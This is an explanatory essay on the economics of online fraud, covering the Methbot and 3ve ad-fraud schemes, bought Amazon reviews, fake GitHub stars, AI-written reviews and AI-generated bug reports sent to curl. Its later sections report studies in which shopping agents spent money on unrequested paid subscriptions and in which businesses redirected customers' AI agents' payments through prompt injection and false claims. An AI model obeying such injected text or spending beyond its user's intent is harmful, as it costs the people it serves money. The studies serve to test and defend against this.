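Most online ad space is sold in automatic auctions. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), a joint report by Google and the ad fraud detection firm White Ops, describes how they work. When someone opens a news page, the publisher's selling platform sends out a bid request, which offers the empty space and describes the site and the visitor. Buying platforms bid for advertisers in the milliseconds before the page loads, and the winner's ad appears. The same space can pass through several auctions before an advertiser gets it, and each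 company along the way keeps a cut of the advertiser's money. The advertiser may never deal with the publisher, so it relies on the bid request to know which site it is buying space on and whether anybody is there. Methbot and 3ve forged both the site and the visitor in these requests.

### Fake visitors on fake pages

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who worked partly from Bulgaria, ran Methbot through his own ad network, Media Methane. Other networks paid it to place ads on publishers' sites. He instead rented more than 2,000 servers in commercial data centers, had them load real ads on blank pages, and labeled those pages as belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including *The New York Times*, according to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. The real sites took no part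 in this. Their servers never received the requests, according to *Methbot, The Fight, The Future*, written for members of IAB, the online advertising trade body.

The servers also had to look like human visitors. They simulated mouse movements, paused videos midway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Zhukov's programmers wrote their own browser, which let them choose what information it sent to ad networks and fraud detectors, as Krebs on Security (2016) described. He leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of large American internet providers, so that traffic from machines in Dallas appeared to come from people's homes.

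3ve was three connected operations. The first ran its bots in data centers but sent their traffic through other people's IP addresses, some belonging to infected computers and many more taken over from companies that were not monitoring them. The second used a network of up to 700,000 infected home and office computers at a time, which opened hidden browsers and visited fake pages without their owners noticing. The third moved from one data center's addresses to another's as defenders blocked them. Together they counterfeited more than 10,000 websites and sold through more than 60,000 seller accounts. At 3 billion bid requests a day, the lower estimate of 3ve's peak, each account averaged about 50,000 requests, so losing one barely reduced the total.

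In November 2018, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged eight men over the two schemes. Three were under arrest abroad and five were at large.

### Five million dollars a day, or seven million in all

White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016 and estimated that it could take in \$2.6 million to \$5.2 million a day. The company multiplied the number of fake views the network could produce by an average price. MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* gives 200–300 million views a day and an average of \$13.04 per thousand, which comes to \$2.6–3.9 million. At that price, \$5.2 million would require about 400 million views a day.

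In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a far smaller loss of \$7.6 million for the whole scheme, based on Google's calculation of what advertisers had paid for ads sent to Methbot's addresses. White Ops' report was never in evidence, so nobody tested its estimate at the trial.

| Figure for Methbot | Basis | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| White Ops | Possible views times average price | \$2.6–5.2 million |
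| Rough industry estimate, 2016 | Replies from people who pay for ads | \$25,000–250,000 |
| Court's loss, if it all fell between October 1 and December 20, 2016 | Payments traced by Google | \$94,000 |
| Court's loss, spread over the whole scheme | The same | \$9,000 |

The last row is an unfair comparison because White Ops was describing the network near its peak, while the court's loss figure covers more than two years. The third row is the highest value the court's figure allows, and it is still only one twenty-eighth of White Ops' lowest estimate.

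Most of the gap probably exists because many of the views offered were never paid for. Some bid requests get no bids, some auctions don't finish, and filters reject some of the rest. The IAB stressed that White Ops had estimated the value of the views and that marketplaces might already have blocked the addresses, in which case nobody got paid. AdExchanger's *Exchanges Downplay Methbot’s Impact, But The Fallout Will Extend Into 2017* collected figures from companies that had checked their records. AppNexus, a large exchange, found less than \$500 in transactions. Index Exchange found 14 views in its December logs, out of billions. The buying platform DataXu put its exposure at about \$700 a day.

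These companies had reason to report small numbers, while a firm that sells fraud detection has reason to report large ones. The court's figure may be too low, because it includes only payments that investigators could trace, and it isn't very precise. The appeals judges agreed that the loss would "easily exceed" \$3.5 million, a threshold in the sentencing guidelines, even if two-thirds of the addresses had nothing to do with Zhukov. A third of \$7.6 million is only \$2.5 million, so the judges are right only if his third of the addresses brought in far more than a third of the money.

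The difference greatly affects how profitable the fraud appears. White Ops put Methbot's running costs at more than \$200,000 a month. At \$3 million a day, Zhukov would have covered a month's costs in under two hours. Prosecutors calculated that he kept 75% of the proceeds, more than \$4.8 million, which implies total proceeds of about \$6.4 million, or roughly \$235,000 a month. At that rate, covering the same costs would have taken 25 days. Costs were presumably lower when the network was small, but on these figures Methbot's margins look thin enough that a modest improvement in filtering could have made it unprofitable.

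Counting bid requests exaggerates even more. At Methbot's average price, 3 billion requests a day would be worth \$39 million a day. *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, gives the alleged loss from 3ve's infected-computer scheme as just over \$29 million in almost three years. Google and White Ops cautioned that more bid requests did not necessarily mean more charges to advertisers.

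Industry-wide totals have the same weakness. Krebs on Security quoted a figure of \$7 billion a year for all online ad fraud. If White Ops had been right about Methbot's takings, that one network would have accounted for 14–27% of that total. Anyone adding such figures together needs to know whether each one counts views offered, views sold, or money that reached the fraudster.

### Data-center addresses and infected homes

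People rarely browse the web from a data center, so a filter that rejects data-center addresses blocks a lot of crude fraud and very few real visitors. Methbot used the forged registrations to get past such filters. White Ops responded by publishing the full list of addresses, which let any exchange block them and trace which seller accounts had used them. Methbot's operators thus lost, in a day, address space that White Ops valued at about \$4 million, which is a large set-up cost (*c* in the break-even condition).

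Blocking addresses works less well against infected home computers, because each address belongs to a real household that may include someone the advertiser wants to reach. Infected machines are also cheap, but antivirus companies keep cleaning them, which is why Methbot's operators had paid to rent servers instead. 3ve combined the two methods and could replace addresses faster than defenders could list them. Its operators also checked whether security companies had flagged particular infected computers.

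Google and White Ops concluded that another blocklist would only interrupt 3ve, so they watched it for months with help from more than a dozen other companies, trying not to alert the operators. Meanwhile, they deployed defenses for their own customers. In late 2018 the FBI took control of 31 internet domains and searched 89 servers. Bid requests from 3ve fell close to zero within 18 hours.

That ended the network, but dealing with the people behind it required arrests. Prosecutors accused one defendant, Sergey Ovsyannikov, of assisting Methbot and then of running the infected-computer scheme, which had begun a year before White Ops exposed Methbot. If the accusation is true, publishing the address list cut off only one of his two sources of income. Google and White Ops observed that the prospect of losing money had not kept fraudsters in general from starting again.

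A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit \$3.8 million. Michael Smith received 18 months for taking a similar sum with music bots, though he had pleaded guilty to a single count.

### Forged site names and ads.txt

Until 2017, a buyer had no easy way to check whether a seller offering ad space on a newspaper's site had any connection with the newspaper. The IAB's technical arm then created ads.txt, a public file that a publisher posts on its own website to list the accounts that may sell its ad space. Fraudsters can put any site's name in a bid request, so the buying platform checks the named site's file, which they can't edit, and rejects the request if the seller isn't listed.

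By November 2018, more than 500,000 sites had such files. Google and White Ops checked 3ve's requests from early 2018 against them and found that 80.3% came from unauthorized sellers. If every company had enforced the lists, those requests would have been unsellable.

The other fifth would have passed an ads.txt check. Sellers the publisher listed directly accounted for 8.6%, and resellers it had authorized accounted for 11%. Ads.txt identifies the seller but not the visitor, so it can't help when bots visit a real site. Some publishers buy visitors from outside companies to increase their audience, and they may believe those visitors are people. There were signs that all three parts of 3ve sold traffic this way.

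The 80% figure also reflects operators who had little reason to adapt yet. Once buyers enforce the lists, a sensible fraudster stops impersonating newspapers' sites and either sends bots to authorized sites or sells space on their own site, with a valid ads.txt file. The second option pays less because buyers bid less for an unknown site. MarTech's prices for Methbot's fake space ranged from \$3.27 to \$36.72 per thousand views. An operator pushed from the average to the bottom of that range would lose three-quarters of the revenue per view. So even where ads.txt doesn't stop the bots, it can reduce *r*, and an operation with Methbot's margins could not have survived such a cut.

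### Simple filters and imitated behavior

The simplest behavioral filters flag visitors who show no sign of human activity, such as mouse movement. Methbot and 3ve both faked these signs, and parts of 3ve also interfered with the measuring code that advertisers attach to their ads. 3ve's malware did not run on computers that appeared to belong to researchers, which delayed the investigation until other security firms helped get around this check.

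Detectors responded by checking whether the details fit together. At Zhukov's trial, a White Ops witness compared people and bots by their internet providers, locations, time-of-day patterns, operating systems, browsers, plug-ins and mouse movements. Each is easy to fake separately, but faking all of them consistently across hundreds of thousands of supposed households is harder, and a single overlooked mismatch can expose the whole group. This method can miss small operators, whose few bots form no visible pattern, and infected computers, where many of the details are genuine.

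Bots that successfully imitate people also corrupt the statistics that advertisers use to judge their ads. Google and White Ops suggest checking a fraud filter against the rate of clicks per view. Bots click on ads too, so removing them should lower that rate. If reported fraud falls but the click rate stays the same, the filter has probably missed the bots.

### Who loses when an ad goes to a bot

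All these defenses depend on companies that earn a little from every ad, fake or not. Ashley Ashford of the measurement firm Telemetry told AdExchanger that Telemetry had been filtering Methbot since at least April 2016, eight months before White Ops exposed it. Telemetry sent a major exchange daily logs of the bad addresses. According to Ashford, the exchange said it couldn't block by address and took no action against the accounts. Ashford did not name the exchange, so its side of the story is missing.

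Zhukov argued on appeal that part of his income was legitimate because some clients knowingly bought nonhuman traffic, for instance to raise their sites' ratings. The judges found no convincing evidence of this for Verta Media, the company whose payments he was contesting and which they described as a co-conspirator, but they accepted that chats with some other customers could be read as showing an interest in bot traffic.

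Kenneth Wilbur and Yi Zhu analyzed the incentive problem for search advertising in *Click Fraud* (2009). If an advertiser values a genuine click at \$1 and knows that 20% of clicks are fake, it bids 80 cents per click. For every 100 genuine clicks, it pays for 125 clicks at a total of \$100, the same as it would without fraud. In this case, the search engine neither gains nor loses by tolerating fake clicks.

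This changes when advertisers are unsure how much fraud there is. Wilbur and Zhu found that in a competitive auction, these advertisers reduce their budgets and the search engine loses revenue, so it has a reason to fight fraud. With less competition, fake clicks can move money from the winning advertiser to the search engine. They recommended that a neutral third party audit the search engines' fraud detection.

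Verification firms now sell something like that audit, but they usually charge by the number of ads they measure, so they too earn more from more traffic. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that researches where ads end up, reported that systems using DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science or HUMAN (formerly White Ops) had for years served major brands' ads to bots, including bots that openly identified themselves. DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had misunderstood the process, and that advertisers don't pay for known bots because DoubleVerify removes those views from the billable count after the ad has run. It sued Adalytics that May.

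Both accounts could be largely true. Adalytics could see ads arriving at bots but not the final invoices, and White Ops' estimate differed from the court's for the same reason. An advertiser could settle the question for its own campaigns by matching delivered ads to billed ones. Removing views from the bill afterwards also misses any bots that the verifier mistook for people.

### Paying late

Fake views are much easier to remove after the event if the money hasn't been paid out yet. White Ops' chief executive, Michael Tiffany, made this point when critics called his firm's estimate inflated. He told AdExchanger that views clear in real time but payments do not, so a quick response could stop Methbot before much money had gone out. Part of the gap between the estimate and the court's loss figure may therefore be money that was never paid because Methbot was exposed.

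Benjamin Edelman proposed deliberately delaying payment to advertising partners in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (2009). An advertiser that pays later has more time to discover fraud and can punish the fraudster by keeping the unpaid earnings. This doesn't require a court, so it works against people prosecutors can't reach.

At 2% daily removal, the invented identity from the break-even example makes a \$15 profit if it is paid at once. If payment comes 30 days late and removal cancels any unpaid earnings, it collects only 55% of its earnings and the profit drops to \$3.64. With a 60-day delay, it collects 30% and loses \$2.56.

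An honest publisher eventually receives its full payment. If it borrows at 10% a year to cover a 60-day wait, the interest comes to about 1.6% of its revenue, which an advertiser could offset by paying slightly more. The wait may be harder on a small website that can't borrow.

Delaying payment reduces a fraudster's earnings only to the extent that fraud is detected during the wait. At a daily removal rate of 0.1%, the fraudster still collects 94% of the earnings after a 60-day delay. Someone in the payment chain must also be willing to withhold the money, and the companies in that chain have mixed incentives.

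### Visitors that are neither people nor fraudsters

AI agents complicate the definition of invalid traffic. A program that opens a shop's website because its user asked for running shoes may be about to buy a pair for that user, so a shop that blocks the program may lose a sale. But if a website counts the program's visit as an ordinary view, an advertiser may pay for an ad that no person saw.

Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, tested how AI agents respond to advertising. They built a working copy of an Austrian newspaper's website and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, ten tasks each, such as subscribing or summarizing the sports news. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 300 trials in all, using a browser tool that reads a page's underlying code. The researchers also ran trials with OpenAI's Operator, which works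 from screenshots.

Across 120 runs of the four tasks that could lead to a subscription, the three models clicked an "Order Now" strip at the bottom of the screen in 79 and a "Subscribe" link at the top in 40. Gemini typed the address directly in the remaining run. None of the models clicked the side banners, which led to the same place. Those banners were linked images, and the models began clicking one only after the researchers laid a button over it in the page's code.

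An advertiser paying per view would have paid for the side banners in every run and got nothing, while one paying per click would have done well from the strip. These click rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing, because the tasks involved requests for subscriptions or something close to them.

Paying only for completed purchases may not solve the problem, because a sale is weaker evidence of human interest when an agent makes it. In one task, the researchers asked the agents to find a contest and enter it. When entry required a paid subscription, GPT-4o and Claude bought one in every run and Gemini in 70%, using invented card details from the prompt. A real customer might well have asked for a refund.

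### How well detectors recognize agents

A website that wants to treat agents separately must first identify them. Some agents announce themselves, and a few can sign their requests cryptographically, but they don't have to. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) therefore looked for differences in how agents use a page. They set up a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and ran seven agents on it 1,000 times each, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions.

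Browser details such as fonts and screen size were a mediocre guide for telling agents from people, because several agents run in ordinary browsers on ordinary computers. Behavior was a far better guide, because people type slowly and unevenly, while agents paste text or type faster than any person could. Agents' pages also jump instead of scrolling smoothly.

The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found, and equals 1 when both are 100%. Classifiers scored 0.82 using browser details alone and 0.999 using behavior alone. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, caught one of the seven agents with its bot detection.

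Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that detectors fail on agents partly because they classify every session as either human or bot. They used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, 5,000 simulated bot sessions, and 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Of four detectors trained only on people and bots, three classified 30–39% of the agents as human, and the fourth classified all the agents as bots.

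With "agent" as a third category, the detectors found every agent in every run. Five measurements of behavior were enough for a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the three categories) of 0.99. The detectors also caught agents that replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements, because the detectors were picking up traces of the automation tool, not the language model's habits of thinking and pausing.

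A single measurement, used alone, also caught 100% of agents, but only by labeling every visitor an agent. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show on its own that a detector can tell agents from people.

### Why laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to fraud

Even when nobody is trying to evade a detector, the samples are too small to show that it is safe to use on real customers. Wang and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data, which included about 109 human sessions. A detector that classified all 109 correctly could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 30,000 visits a day on a site with a million daily human visits. In the three-class study, one of the detectors with a macro-F1 of 0.99 mislabeled about 1.5% of the people, mostly as bots.

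The samples were also narrow, with all the students coming from one university. The CAPTCHA solvers used only a mouse, whereas Claude filled in forms and scrolled through articles, so a detector might have learned to tell the tasks apart. Choudhary and colleagues tested this by removing the measurements most closely tied to the task, and the detectors still caught every agent. But they simulated the bots by drawing numbers from distributions they had chosen, so the bot results depend on how realistic those distributions were.

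The more serious limitation is that the agents in these studies mostly weren't trying to avoid detection. Their developers had built them to finish tasks and had no reason to care whether their typing looked human. When Wang and colleagues told the agents not to paste text in the forum task, Claude entered it with keystrokes instead, so one sentence in a prompt was enough to change a trait the classifier relied on. Claude still typed far too fast for a person.

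All the disguises in the three-class study used the same automation tool, and traces of that tool made the agents detectable. The researchers did not test other ways of controlling a computer, which they say would probably need different detection methods. Methbot's programmers wrote an entire browser to get past the detectors of 2016. A fraudster with similar resources would stop using a tool after learning that it leaves traces, so detectors will face disguises at least as hard to detect as those in the study.

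Current detectors may be good enough for agents that don't disguise themselves, and a shop could use them to decide which visitors get a simpler page. Billing advertisers is harder because a fraudster could send an ordinary commercial agent to their own website to view the ads. Even a perfect three-class detector would label that visit "agent", without telling the advertiser whether a customer had sent it.

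## Bought reviews and GitHub stars

Unlike a fake ad view, which earns money once, a fake review can keep earning money until the shop deletes it. The seller pays for the review once, and it raises the product's rating, search ranking and sales.

### How Amazon sellers bought reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied this trade in the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with roughly 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews. Facebook periodically deleted the groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

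A seller would post a photo of a product and ask for reviews. Anyone who replied got search terms instead of a link, because a link might have alerted Amazon. The reviewer found the product, paid full price, waited about ten days and posted a detailed five-star review. The seller then refunded the reviewer through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging \$6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labeled the review a "Verified Purchase".

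Research assistants joined the groups, picked posts more or less at random and used the search terms to find the products on Amazon. They collected about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers tracked each product's reviews, sales rank and search position. Few of the products were new or badly rated. When recruiting began, the median product was five months old and had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars.

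The refund looks expensive, but most of the money comes back to the seller, because Amazon treats the purchase as an ordinary sale. The seller loses the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. If *g* is the gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) and Amazon's commission is 8%, the number of additional genuine sales that pays for one fake review is

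(1.175 − *g*) / (*g* − 0.08)

The table applies this to a product that sells for \$25. The first two rows are the study's own example, and the others extend it.

| Cost of making the product | Cost of one fake review | Profit per genuine sale | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$20 | \$24.38 | \$3 | 8.1 |
| \$15 | \$19.38 | \$8 | 2.4 |
| \$10 | \$14.38 | \$13 | 1.1 |
| \$5 | \$9.38 | \$18 | 0.5 |

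At a given price, fake reviews are therefore most profitable for the product that is cheapest to make. A fake one-star review of a rival's product costs much more, because the rival keeps the purchase price.

### What the reviews did for sales

Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The higher ratings lasted only two to four weeks. Search position also improved, and it was still better two months after recruiting stopped.

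Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, but that includes the reviewers' own purchases. Many sellers also cut prices and bought ads at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The 74 products whose sellers happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time gained few reviews, if any. The researchers compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers recruited at other times.

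Amazon's best-selling product has a sales rank of 1, so a lower number is better. The rank number fell by about 16% for the products that kept their reviews and rose by about 22% for those that lost reviews in the purge. Relative to the first group, the purged products ended up with a number 45.5% higher, according to the 2021 paper. Reviewers were buying products in both groups, so their purchases probably don't explain the gap, though 74 products is a small group for comparison.

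After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell again. The average rating dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, according to the researchers' summary, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began did worst. Two months after recruiting ended, more than a fifth of their new ratings were one-star.

Some economic models predict that fake reviews can be as harmless as advertising if sellers buy them to get good but unknown products noticed. In that case, ratings should have stayed high once genuine customers were writing the reviews. The one-star reviews suggest instead that most of these products were poor, although some customers may have given one star just to correct an inflated average.

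### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers publish code in projects called repositories. Users can give a repository a star to bookmark it or show approval. Programmers look at stars when they choose software, and investors look at them when they judge start-ups.

A star costs far less than a verified review. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found merchants charging between 10 cents and \$1.62 per star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. Some promised instant delivery, and the slowest took up to 30 days.

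The researchers built a tool called StarScout, which searches public records of GitHub activity for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one repository, does almost nothing else and never returns. The second is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. To count as the second pattern, a group must include at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. This pattern is hard to avoid because a merchant selling stars can make accounts look realistic but still has to deliver orders on time.

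StarScout flagged 6.0 million suspected fake stars among the 326 million given between July 2019 and December 2024. Some went to popular repositories that had probably not paid for them, since fake accounts seem to star well-known projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had at least one month in which they received more than 50 fake stars and most of their new stars were fake. Fakes also had to make up more than a tenth of all the stars a repository had ever received. That left 3.81 million suspected fake stars, given to 18,617 repositories by about 301,000 accounts.

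Nobody can tell from a star alone whether it was bought, so the researchers tested the tool indirectly. The tool found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that a security firm had already exposed. The researchers also checked how many of the suspects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| Share deleted from GitHub | Repositories | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
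| Random sample | 5% | 4% |
| All suspects | 70% | 19% |
| Suspects left after filtering | 90% | 57% |

The 3.81 million figure therefore has stronger evidence behind it than the six million in the paper's title. Deletion is still imperfect evidence, because GitHub may have removed a repository for spreading malware, regardless of who starred it. The researchers also note that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories, it would wrongly flag about 180, so they avoided naming any that were not obviously malicious.

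Many of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers believe most of them spread malware. One had 111 stars, at least 109 of them apparently fake, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency. In a random sample of surviving repositories, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations and 15% were AI projects.

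### Whether fake stars work

Hao He and colleagues also measured whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. For a 1% increase in real stars, the figures were 0.36% and 0.15%. From the third month on, fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. These correlations may not be causal, since a careless developer might both buy stars and lose users.

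A boost of less than two months is little use to a start-up that wants lasting users, but it is long enough to spread malware. Most repositories with fake-star campaigns (84%) were active for less than ten days.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) report a randomized experiment that detected no effect of added GitHub stars on downloads after three months. They identified 622 new Python packages in April 2023 and randomly chose 100 to receive stars. Acquaintances of the researchers starred all 100, and 25 of the packages also got 50 purchased stars each. Compared with the untreated packages, the median gain was 19 stars for packages without purchased stars and 69 for those with them. In a second experiment, using a script to raise packages' download counts from about 20 to 100 also had no detectable effect.

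The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, but they cover only small purchases. Shen and Sood acknowledge that a larger purchase might persuade developers, and that their experiments could not detect whether just one company had installed malicious software, which may be all an attacker needs. They also did not test whether stars impress investors.

Fake stars may distort comparisons of AI software in particular. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined popular tools for building systems of AI agents. It flagged a star if it had at least two warning signs, such as a week-old account, an empty profile or a sudden burst of stars. Most of the flagged stars on one tool, Langflow, came from accounts created the same day they starred it. These accounts could belong to bots or to newcomers who joined GitHub because of Langflow.

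### Reviews written by language models

A GitHub star contains no text, so language models have little effect on its price. They affect the price of a review more on sites where anyone can post, because writing the review was most of the work there and now costs almost nothing. On sites that require a purchase, as in the \$19.38 example, writing was never the main expense.

Readers can no longer rely on the writing to expose a fake review. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested 300 UK adults on 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. They had prompted the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes for every ten reviews. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate of chance, and were too suspicious of praise. Language models did no better and tended to label reviews as real.

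The judges saw only the reviews, but a shop can also check what the reviewer bought and who else reviewed the same products. Detectors trained for the task can do better than people. However, studies cited by Meng and colleagues suggest they may fail on text from an unfamiliar generator, as Deezer's detector did with music.

It is hard for outsiders to measure how many reviews on large sites are AI-written. The most relevant official figure is a 2023 UK government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites is fake, but that figure includes fakes written by people. Even an accurate count of AI-written reviews could include genuine ones, since an honest customer can ask a chatbot to write up a complaint.

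### When AI agents read the ratings

AI models increasingly read product reviews too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30–45% of US consumers use generative AI to research products and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), all three models tested were more likely to choose products with higher ratings and more reviews, and GPT-4.1 gave ratings the most weight.

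In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested whether businesses could manipulate customers' AI agents. In a simulated market, these agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as restaurant awards they had never won, invented reviews from "50,000+ satisfied customers", or warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used text disguised as instructions to the AI model, a technique called prompt injection.

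Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant. They usually sent the manipulative business less than one of three possible payments, although Gemini averaged 1.6 in the restaurant market under the stronger prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake credentials and invented reviews also increased the two small models' payments to it.

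But even a model that ignores false claims may choose sellers poorly. The models accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 always did in some conditions, so a seller could gain more by replying quickly than by faking reviews.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put a monetary value on such claims. They showed AI models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six of the sentences each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or from \$0.96 to \$12.84 on \$60 headphones.

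A model can reasonably prefer the more popular of two otherwise identical products if the claim of popularity is true, but here the seller writes the claim and the model cannot check it. Adding the claim to a product description is free, whereas the Amazon seller in the earlier example paid \$19.38 for each human reviewer.

The sentences worked better in this test than most false claims did on the stronger models in Microsoft's market. One likely reason is that the two products were otherwise identical, while Microsoft's agents could compare menus, prices and services. The two tests also used different models. Newer models can still be vulnerable. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that adding a prestigious affiliation to a research paper reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at judging papers by up to 32.5%. Claims of authority and popularity also affected models' choices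 in its shopping tests.

### Verified purchases and deleted reviews

Accepting reviews only from buyers raises the set-up cost, *c*, of each fake from almost nothing to most of the cost of a product. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now open to automated fraud. But a purchase does not prove the review is honest. Of the reviews that Amazon deleted from the products in the Facebook study, 98% came from verified purchases, as did 96% of those it left up.

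Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on those products, after a median of 53 days and an average of more than 100. Half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Sellers had made many of the sales before Amazon deleted the reviews.

Faster deletion can work, since products caught in the March 2020 purge got no boost in sales. Amazon had focused on reviewers instead of products, and identifying one paid reviewer can expose fake reviews for many sellers. Sherry He and colleagues also suggest that Amazon lower offenders' positions in search results, which had stayed high even after it deleted their reviews. Amazon has mixed incentives because it earns a commission even on fake purchases but loses if shoppers stop trusting its ratings.

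GitHub sometimes removed the fake stars from a malicious repository but left the repository online. Hao He and colleagues reported 130 phishing repositories, and by August 2025 all were gone. The researchers recommend that GitHub use suspicious stars to find malware and give more weight to stars from established users, an idea that trust graphs extend. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) extends StarScout into a broader detector of abuse on GitHub.

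### The FTC rule

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule against fake reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it bans reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, payment on condition that a review is positive, and the suppression of negative reviews. It also bans buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as bot-generated followers or views. The FTC can sue directly in federal court and seek up to \$53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

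The FTC took its first step to enforce the Consumer Review Rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name (Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real*, 2025). The companies had five days to respond, and the FTC had not yet determined that any of them had broken the rule, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025). Federal authorities have also sued Premium Home Service, seeking civil penalties. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar suit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

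The maximum fine is large enough to deter sellers even if the FTC rarely catches them. Suppose a fake review brings in ten additional sales of the \$25 product, which costs \$15 to make. The seller earns \$80 from those sales, or about \$61 after paying for the review. The average gain would disappear if the FTC collected the full fine for one in every 875 such reviews.

Collecting it from the sellers in the Facebook study would be difficult. The researchers found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. For these sellers, having their Amazon accounts closed is the more realistic penalty.

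## Bug bounties and magazine submissions flooded with generated text

Unlike fake reviews and stars, a generated bug report or short story does harm even when nobody believes it, because somebody has to read it before rejecting it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, quotes figures from the firm Contrast Security in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). According to the firm, an AI scan of one large business application cost \$315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them for 30 minutes each came to \$128,000 in engineers' time, or about \$36 per finding.

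### How the queue fills up

Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. A security team of seven, most of whom work on curl part-time, reviews reports of suspected vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each. If an average of 3.5 people spend an hour each on a report, and 5% of reports are valid, the team spends 70 hours reading reports for each real vulnerability.

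The table applies the same 3.5 hours to other periods. The April 2026 figures come from Stenberg's weekly email of April 11, 2026, and from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes one of his posts. The October figure is an extrapolation from several days on which, according to his email of October 24, 2026, about ten reports arrived.

| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed | Reading a week | Reading per confirmed vulnerability |
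|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | 1.7 | 15.4% | 6 hours | 23 hours |
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 5% | 7 hours | 70 hours |
| April 2026 | 7 | 15–16% | 25 hours | 23 hours |
| October 2026, at the peak | 70 | Unknown | 245 hours | Unknown |

At the October rate, all seven members would have had to read for 35 hours a week. The real increase in workload was probably steeper, because the team could dismiss most of the early nonsense in minutes, while recent reports each take hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides.

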